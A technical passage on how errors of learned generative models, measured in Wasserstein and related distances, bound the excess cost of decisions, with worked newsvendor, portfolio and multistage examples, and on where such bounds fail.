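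For an investor who maximizes expected return, the slope is ‖z‖, the length of the vector of holdings. It is 1 for a single stock and 0.1 for 100 equal holdings, so the penalty favours diversification. For a newsvendor with unbounded demand, the slope is €120 at every order, so the penalty is the same for all orders and the robust order equals the plug-in order. With r = 3 and a learned mean of 103, the seller still orders 106.6 units, and the worst-case cost is €2,009, compared with a true expected cost of €1,667.

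If the ball contains the true distribution, the true expected cost of every decision is at most its worst-case cost. The robust decision therefore comes with an upper limit on its own cost. Comparing it with the best decision z* also gives

excess risk ≤ 2r · Lip(c(z*; x, ·)).

The robust bound depends only on the slope at the best decision. The three-bracket proof for the plug-in decision uses the average of the slopes at ẑ and z*. If the plug-in portfolio is a single stock and the best portfolio has 100 equal holdings, the plug-in bound is 1.1·W1 and the robust bound is 0.2·r.

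The guarantee holds only if the radius r is at least the W1 error at the covariate value x in question, and the rate theorems do not specify their constants. Suppose a single shop has 10,000 days of data and demand spans an interval of length 1. A rate of n^(−1/3) then gives 0.046, so the radius would be 5% of the range with a constant of 1 and 93% with a constant of 20. Even if the shop knew its average error, it could conclude only that the error exceeds ten times the average on at most 10% of days. The shop also cannot measure the error at a given x directly, because it has at most one outcome there.

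### Choosing the radius in practice

Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build the ball around the scenarios of a generator at one value of x, and allow only distributions that a chosen family of generators can produce. The method needs only samples from the original generator. It measures distance with the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed version of the squared W2 distance. For two sets of M scenarios, the two quantities differ by at most ε·log M, where ε is the amount of smoothing. Any distribution in a ball of radius ρ therefore changes the average cost of a decision by at most

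L·√(ρ + ε·log M).

This limits how pessimistic the worst case can be. No theorem in the paper shows that the ball contains the true distribution, and restricting the ball to one family of generators can exclude that distribution even when the distance is small.

The paper uses a fixed radius in its simulated newsvendor problem. For real retail sales, it computes a risk score from recent demand and enlarges the radius on riskier days, using a rule calibrated on validation data. For a robot crossing a space among pedestrians, the score is the collision probability that the original generator predicts for the robot's plan. In every case the radius is a tuning parameter and is not based on an estimate of the generator's actual error.

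The comparison includes two other robust methods. KL reweighting changes the probabilities of the generated scenarios, and the W2 ball moves the scenarios freely.

| Measure | No robustness | KL reweighting | W2 ball | Restricted to generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated newsvendor, excess cost on rare days | 22.6 | 26.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Simulated newsvendor, excess cost on frequent days | 13.6 | 28.4 | 13.7 | 6.6 |
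| Retail sales, average cost | 1,230 | 1,459 | 1,213 | 1,203 |
| Robot, collisions in 200 tasks | 22 | 14 | 34 | 11 |
| Robot, arrivals in 200 tasks | 200 | 200 | 142 | 195 |

On rare days in the simulation, Zhang and colleagues cut the excess cost by 60%, a saving of 2.5% of the total cost. On the retail data they save 2.2%, compared with 1.4% for the W2 ball. Restricting how scenarios can move matters most for the robot. Without the restriction, the scenarios include pedestrian paths that no one would walk, and the robot often fails to arrive.

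Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, draw the ball around the generator's parameters. The adversary may change the network's weights by a total length of at most ρ. They assume that some network in this ball produces the true conditional distribution at x. Their theorem then gives, with high probability and for all decisions at once,

true expected cost ≤ worst-case average over N scenarios + simulation error − slack.

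The simulation error is of order 1/√N and depends on the complexity of the set of decisions but not on the number of network parameters. The slack is the smallest gap, over all decisions, between the worst-case and true expected costs, so a larger ball can offset more of the simulation error.

A distance between parameters does not translate directly into units of the outcome. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every scenario unchanged, but it changes which distributions lie within a given parameter distance. A user therefore cannot set ρ from a bound on W1. Zhang and Li choose ρ = 0.3 on 100 validation days and test it on the next 100.

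In a controlled experiment, they treat one trained generator as the truth and fit another to its output. The investor maximizes a quadratic utility.

| Portfolio | Utility expected in planning | Utility under the true generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0103 | 0.0045 |
| Robust | 0.0028 | 0.0045 |

Robustness did not improve the objective, but it replaced a large overestimate with a smaller underestimate. It also reduced the largest fall in portfolio value from 6.3% to 3.9%.

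On real returns of ten randomly chosen stocks, averaged over 19 runs, the robust portfolio had a daily standard deviation of 1.34%, against 1.86% for the ordinary one, and nearly the same mean return. The average utility estimated from these figures is −0.03% a day for the robust portfolio and −0.12% for the ordinary one. The experiment did not include an equal-weight portfolio, so it does not show whether the gain requires an adversarial generator or only more diversification.

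## What a Wasserstein bound on excess risk does not cover

The inequality h(ẑ) − h(z*) ≤ 2L · W1 guarantees low excess risk only if the cost is L-Lipschitz in the outcome, the seller decides only once, the decision does not influence the outcome, and W1 is small at the covariate value the seller faces. If any of these conditions fails, the excess risk can be large even when the reported W1 error is small. Conversely, a model with a large W1 error can still lead to optimal decisions.

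### Costs that jump at a threshold

A Wasserstein bound on excess risk does not cover a cost that jumps, because such a cost has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Suppose a firm is certain to need 100 tonnes of storage, the model predicts 99.9 tonnes with certainty, and the warehouse holds 99.95. W1 is 0.1, but the model puts the chance of an overflow at 0 when the true chance is 1. If an overflow costs €1,000 and renting extra space costs €50, a manager who trusts the model does not rent the space and pays €950 more than necessary.

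Reducing the W1 error need not reduce the error in the probability of exceeding a threshold. In *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances*, Pagès and Panloup (2026) compare a distribution that always gives ½ with one that gives ½ or ½ + 1/(2k) with equal odds. The W1 distance between them is 1/(4k), which tends to zero as k grows, but their probabilities of an outcome above ½ differ by one half for every k.

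The repair is a limit on how much probability can sit close to the threshold. If one of the two distributions has a density of at most B, then for every threshold y

|P(Y ≤ y) − P̂(Y ≤ y)| ≤ √(2B · W1).

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) proves this by replacing the jump with a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance ε. The ramp has slope 1/ε, so its expected values under the two distributions differ by at most W1/ε. Under the distribution with the bounded density, the expected values of the ramp and the jump differ by at most Bε/2. The sum W1/ε + Bε/2 is smallest at ε = √(2W1/B), which gives the bound. Gaunt and Li (2022) point out in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* that any W1 bound against a distribution with a bounded density therefore also bounds the difference in every threshold probability.

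For normal demand with standard deviation 20, the maximum density B is about 0.02, so a W1 error of 0.1 changes the probability that demand is below any given threshold by at most √(2B·W1), or 6.3 percentage points. The square root is unavoidable in general. In the newsvendor example, moving all the probability between 103.6 and 106.6 units to 106.6 gives a W1 distance of 0.087 and lowers the probability that demand is at most 106.5 by about 5.6 points, close to the bound of 5.9.

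If the seller pays a fixed penalty F when demand exceeds the chosen capacity, the three-bracket argument bounds the excess risk by 2F · √(2B · W1). Halving this bound requires cutting the W1 error to a quarter. For the single strawberry shop, whose W1 rate is n^(−1/3), that takes 64 times as much data, whereas halving the W1 error takes eight times as much. For a chain whose shops share one warehouse, the same inequality applies to total demand. With forty shops, the W1 error of the total is at most √40 ≈ 6.3 times the W1 error of the vector of demands.

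The guarantee is also informative only if the density bound B is moderate. A diffusion model's output always contains a little noise, so its density is bounded even when demand is certain. But if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 tonnes, B is about 40, and a W1 error of 0.1 gives a bound of 2.8 on a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

### Covariates that were rare in training

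An average W1 error of 0.01 kg can come from an error of 1 kg on the 1% of days with a storm and no error on other days. At a cost of up to €4 per kilogram, the average excess risk is then at most €0.08. Suppose the shop's owner opens a second branch on the coast, where half of all days are stormy, and uses the same model there. The average error rises to 0.5 kg and the bound to €4, although the model and the conditional distributions are the same. Only the mix of covariates has changed, which statisticians call covariate shift.

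The regret theorems exclude it. Hong and colleagues, for example, assume that the covariate at decision time is an independent draw from the distribution that produced the training data. A bound survives if no covariate becomes too much more common. Let p be the density of covariates in training and q their density in use. If q(x) ≤ ρ · p(x) for every x, then

average W1 error in use ≤ ρ · average W1 error in training,

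because each x counts at most ρ times as much as before. On the coast, ρ is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and the bound of 0.5 kg is exact.

The ratio ρ is infinite if the model meets covariates that never occurred in training, and also in milder cases. Suppose temperatures are normal with mean 15 degrees and standard deviation 5 in training, and the mean in use is 17. The ratio q/p then grows without limit on hot days, but such days are rare. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality handles this case:

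average W1 error in use ≤ √(average of (q/p)² in training) · √(average of W1² in training).

The first factor is 1.08 for a shift of 2 degrees and 7.4 for a shift of 10 degrees. But the second factor requires a bound on the mean squared W1 error. Park and colleagues prove one for their local averages, while the diffusion theorem of Tang and colleagues bounds only the mean W1 error.

The TV bounds for diffusion models are less sensitive to the shift, because they scale with the square root of an average squared score error. Multiplying that average by 50 multiplies the TV bound by √50 ≈ 7. For a single covariate value, Fu and colleagues' distribution shift coefficient is always smaller than the density ratio, because a restricted network may be unable to treat the new covariates very differently from those in the data.

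A firm can estimate q/p from covariates alone, before it sees any outcomes at the new location. This does not protect it against a change in the conditional distribution, for instance if customers on the coast buy more strawberries in the same weather. By the triangle inequality, the bound then adds the W1 distance between the old and new conditional distributions to the model's error, and the firm can estimate that distance only from outcomes at the new location.

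### Costs without an upper limit on their slope

A small W1 distance does not guarantee a small excess risk when the loss is not Lipschitz. Suppose flood damage, in millions of euros, is the square of the water's height in metres. The true distribution puts probability 1/k on a height of √k and the rest on zero, while the model puts all probability on zero. The W1 distance between them is 1/√k, which goes to zero as k grows, but the expected damage is €1 million for every k. If full insurance costs €0.5 million, a town that relies on the model does not buy it, and its excess risk is €0.5 million even when W1 is 0.01.

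W2 equals 1 for every k, so it detects the missing floods. It also detects errors in variance. According to Pagès and Panloup, the W2 distance shrinks to zero exactly when the distributions converge in distribution and their second moments also converge. However, the constants in W2 bounds can be too loose to be useful, as in portfolio choice.

A W1 bound can still give a guarantee for squared cost if a higher moment is also bounded. Suppose E[Y⁴] is at most M under both distributions. If the squared cost is capped at R², the capped cost has slope at most 2R, so it contributes at most 2R · W1 to the error, and the part above the cap contributes at most M/R². With M = 3, the value for a standard normal outcome, and W1 = 0.01, the best R is about 6.7 and the error is at most about 0.20. When R is chosen this way, the bound shrinks like W1^(2/3). No single M works for the flood example, because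 its fourth moment is k, which grows without limit.

A Wasserstein bound on the error in a variable does not by itself bound the error in its exponential. This matters for models of share prices, which often learn the logarithms of prices, because a small error in a large logarithm becomes a large error in the price. Aghapour, Bayraktar and Yuan (2025), in *Dynamic data generation and dynamic portfolio selection*, assume that e^(a|Y|) has a bounded mean for some a above 2, where Y is the log price. If the error in log prices is at most 1, the error in prices is then at most a constant times the error in log prices to the power (a − 2)/a. They measure both errors in a version of W2 for processes over time. Halving the bound on the price error requires reducing the error in log prices to a quarter of its size when a = 4, and to an eighth when a = 3.

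### A large distance and no loss

If the loss is the squared difference between the decision and the outcome, the best decision is the mean, so any model with the correct mean has no excess risk. For example, a model that predicts exactly 60 kg of strawberries every day, when the truth is 20 or 100 kg with equal odds, has no excess risk under this loss despite a W1 error of 40 kg. Using the same model to decide how much to stock would cost the shop €60 a day.

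With many outcomes, this difference determines whether learning is feasible. Suppose there are five covariates, 100 outcomes and smoothness 1 throughout. The error in the mean shrinks like n^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as much data. The W1 bound of Tang and colleagues shrinks like n^(−2/107), so halving it takes about 10¹⁶ times as much. In the larger class that Park and colleagues study, the best possible rate is n^(−1/56), and halving the error takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as much. A firm with 10,000 records could halve its error in the mean with 1.3 million records, but no firm could collect enough data to halve the W1 bound. A slow W1 rate is therefore weak evidence that decisions will be poor.

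A distance that uses only smoother test functions fixes this. In this example, it reaches the rate n^(−1/7) once the test functions have about 14.3 derivatives, and the linear functions that determine the mean have infinitely many. De Bortoli (2025) takes a similar approach in *Dimension-free error estimate for diffusion model and optimal scheduling*. He argues that Wasserstein bounds scale too badly with dimension to be practical for high-dimensional data, and instead bounds a diffusion model's error in the expected value of a function with bounded first and second derivatives.

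The decision discrepancy of Xie and colleagues, the largest error in the expected cost of any decision, is narrower still, but it also includes errors that don't change the ranking of decisions. With the cost ½(z − y)², the model that always predicts 60 kg underestimates the expected cost of every decision by 800, half the variance of demand. The discrepancy is therefore 800, although the ranking of decisions is correct. Subtracting ½y², which does not depend on the decision, from the cost reduces the discrepancy to zero.

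### Decisions in several stages

A W1 bound on whole paths of outcomes does not limit the excess risk of someone who decides step by step as information arrives. Qu and Tran (2021) illustrate this in *Entropic regularization of the Nested Distance* with a buyer who must purchase one item on one of three dates.

Suppose a buyer needs an item by the day after tomorrow. Its price is €100 today and will be €200 or €0 on the last day, with equal odds. Tomorrow's true price reveals which, because it is €100.01 before a rise and €99.99 before a fall. The best plan is to wait, buy tomorrow if the price is €100.01, and otherwise get the item for free the day after. The expected cost is about €50. The model, however, has learned that tomorrow's price is always €100. Under the model every plan costs €100 on average, so the buyer may buy today, which gives an excess risk of about €50. The learned price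 paths differ from the true ones by only one cent, so W1 is 0.01.

The three-bracket argument fails because the cost of a fixed plan can jump. Under the plan "buy tomorrow if the price is above €100, and otherwise the day after", a two-cent difference in tomorrow's price can change the cost by about €100. The argument works if plans must respond gradually to prices. Aghapour and colleagues show that, under moment conditions on prices, the performance of a plan with a bounded Lipschitz constant changes by at most a constant times W2. The guarantee then holds only relative to other gradual plans, which cannot exploit the one-cent signal.

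To cover all plans, we need a distance that accounts for what is known at each date. W1 pairs complete paths, so it can match each true path with the learned path that ends at the same price. The nested distance is the smallest average distance between paths when each next step must be paired using only the two histories so far. *Data-driven Multistage Distributionally Robust Linear Optimization with Nested Distance* (2024) notes that other fields call the nested distance the adapted Wasserstein distance or the bicausal transport distance.

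We can compute the nested distance backwards. After a price of €100.01, the final price is certain to be €200. After the model's price of €100, it is €200 or €0 with equal probability, so the W1 distance between the two forecasts is €100. The other branch gives the same result. Adding the €0.01 difference in tomorrow's price gives a nested distance of €100.01, which reflects the error that W1 misses.

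Pflug and Pichler proved in 2012 that, under regularity conditions, the optimal costs under two processes differ by at most a constant times their nested distance. *Nested distance for stagewise-independent processes* (2017) shows that the nested distance equals the sum of the W1 distances at each date if the outcomes at different dates are independent.

When stages depend on each other, forecast errors can grow from one stage to the next. Let εₜ bound the error in the forecast for stage t, and let κₜ bound the factor by which a gap between two histories can widen in that stage. *Approximation of Multistage Stochastic Processes* proves that the nested distance is at most the sum of the εₜ, each multiplied by the κ of every later stage. With five stages and every εₜ equal to 1 kg, the bound is 5 kg if every κ is 1, and 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 kg if every κ is 2. The theorem requires εₜ to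 bound the error for every possible history, but the diffusion theorems bound the error only on average.

Aghapour and colleagues work with the average. Their diffusion model generates one date at a time, given the path so far, and they bound its adapted W2 distance from the truth. This is difficult because training measures the score error along true histories, whereas the sampler continues from histories it has generated. Their proof takes a square root at each further stage, so for paths of length T, the bound on the squared distance contains the score error to the power 1/2^(T−1). With T = 5, halving that term requires a score error about 65,000 times smaller. They attribute this exponent to the generality of their assumptions, and it disappears if dependence on the past decays quickly enough in both the true and the learned process.

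They also extend the bound to decisions. If a plan with a bounded Lipschitz constant is within ε of the best mean–variance value under the model, then under the truth it falls short of the best value by at most ε plus a constant times the adapted distance. This assumes bounded holdings and limits on the moments of prices.

Raw records lead to the opposite error from the buyer's model. If no two recorded paths have the same price on the second date, each second-date price has only one recorded continuation. A planner who treats the records as the full set of scenarios will believe that the second-date price determines all later prices, even when it gives no information about them. Adding more records does not correct this error.

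### Decisions that change the outcome

In every example so far, the decision affects the cost but not the outcome. Aghapour and colleagues explicitly assume this by taking their investor to be too small to move prices. The assumption fails for a shop that sets prices or advertises.

Suppose the strawberry seller bought a €50 advertisement on exactly the days when she knew a coach party had booked, but did not record the bookings. Her data show 100 kg of demand on every day with an advertisement and 20 kg on every other day. A model that takes the advertisement as its covariate learns both distributions exactly, so its W1 error is zero. It predicts 80 kg more demand with an advertisement, worth €160 at a profit of €2 per kilogram, so she starts advertising every day. The advertisements have no effect on demand, so her excess risk is €50 a day.

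The model has learned what demand was on days when she chose to advertise, whereas the decision depends on what demand would be if she advertised. The two distributions agree if she records everything that influenced both her choice and demand, or if she chooses the advertising days at random. With P(·|x, z) for the distribution that decision z would produce, the three-bracket argument then gives

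excess risk ≤ L · (W1 error at ẑ + W1 error at z*).

The errors now concern two particular decisions, and the training data may contain few examples of either. The optimizer makes this worse because it favours decisions whose costs the model underestimates. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse. If the shop tried each of K options equally often at random, the sum of the two errors is at most K times the average error over all the options. With two options, this gives the original bound of 2L times the average error.

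### Data that are not independent

The excess-risk inequality does not require independent data, but the rates for W1 proved by Fu and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Park and colleagues all assume n independent pairs.

Suppose a coach company tosses a fair coin each January to decide whether to stop at the shop every day that year or not at all. Ten years of records contain 3,650 days but only ten coin tosses. If the shop estimates the long-run probability of a coach day from these records, the resulting demand distribution has an average W1 error of 9.8 kg, compared with 0.5 kg if the company had tossed the coin every day.

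A better covariate can remove most of the problem. With yesterday's demand as an input, the model can forecast today's almost perfectly on every day except the first of January. Where no such covariate exists, the seller can adjust the sample size for the dependence between days. Suppose the correlation between consecutive days is c and decays geometrically with the gap between days. For estimating an average, n days are then equivalent to about n · (1 − c)/(1 + c) independent ones. With c = 0.9, 10,000 days count as roughly 526. At a rate of n^(−1/3), the error is about 2.7 times as large as the formula for independent data gives.
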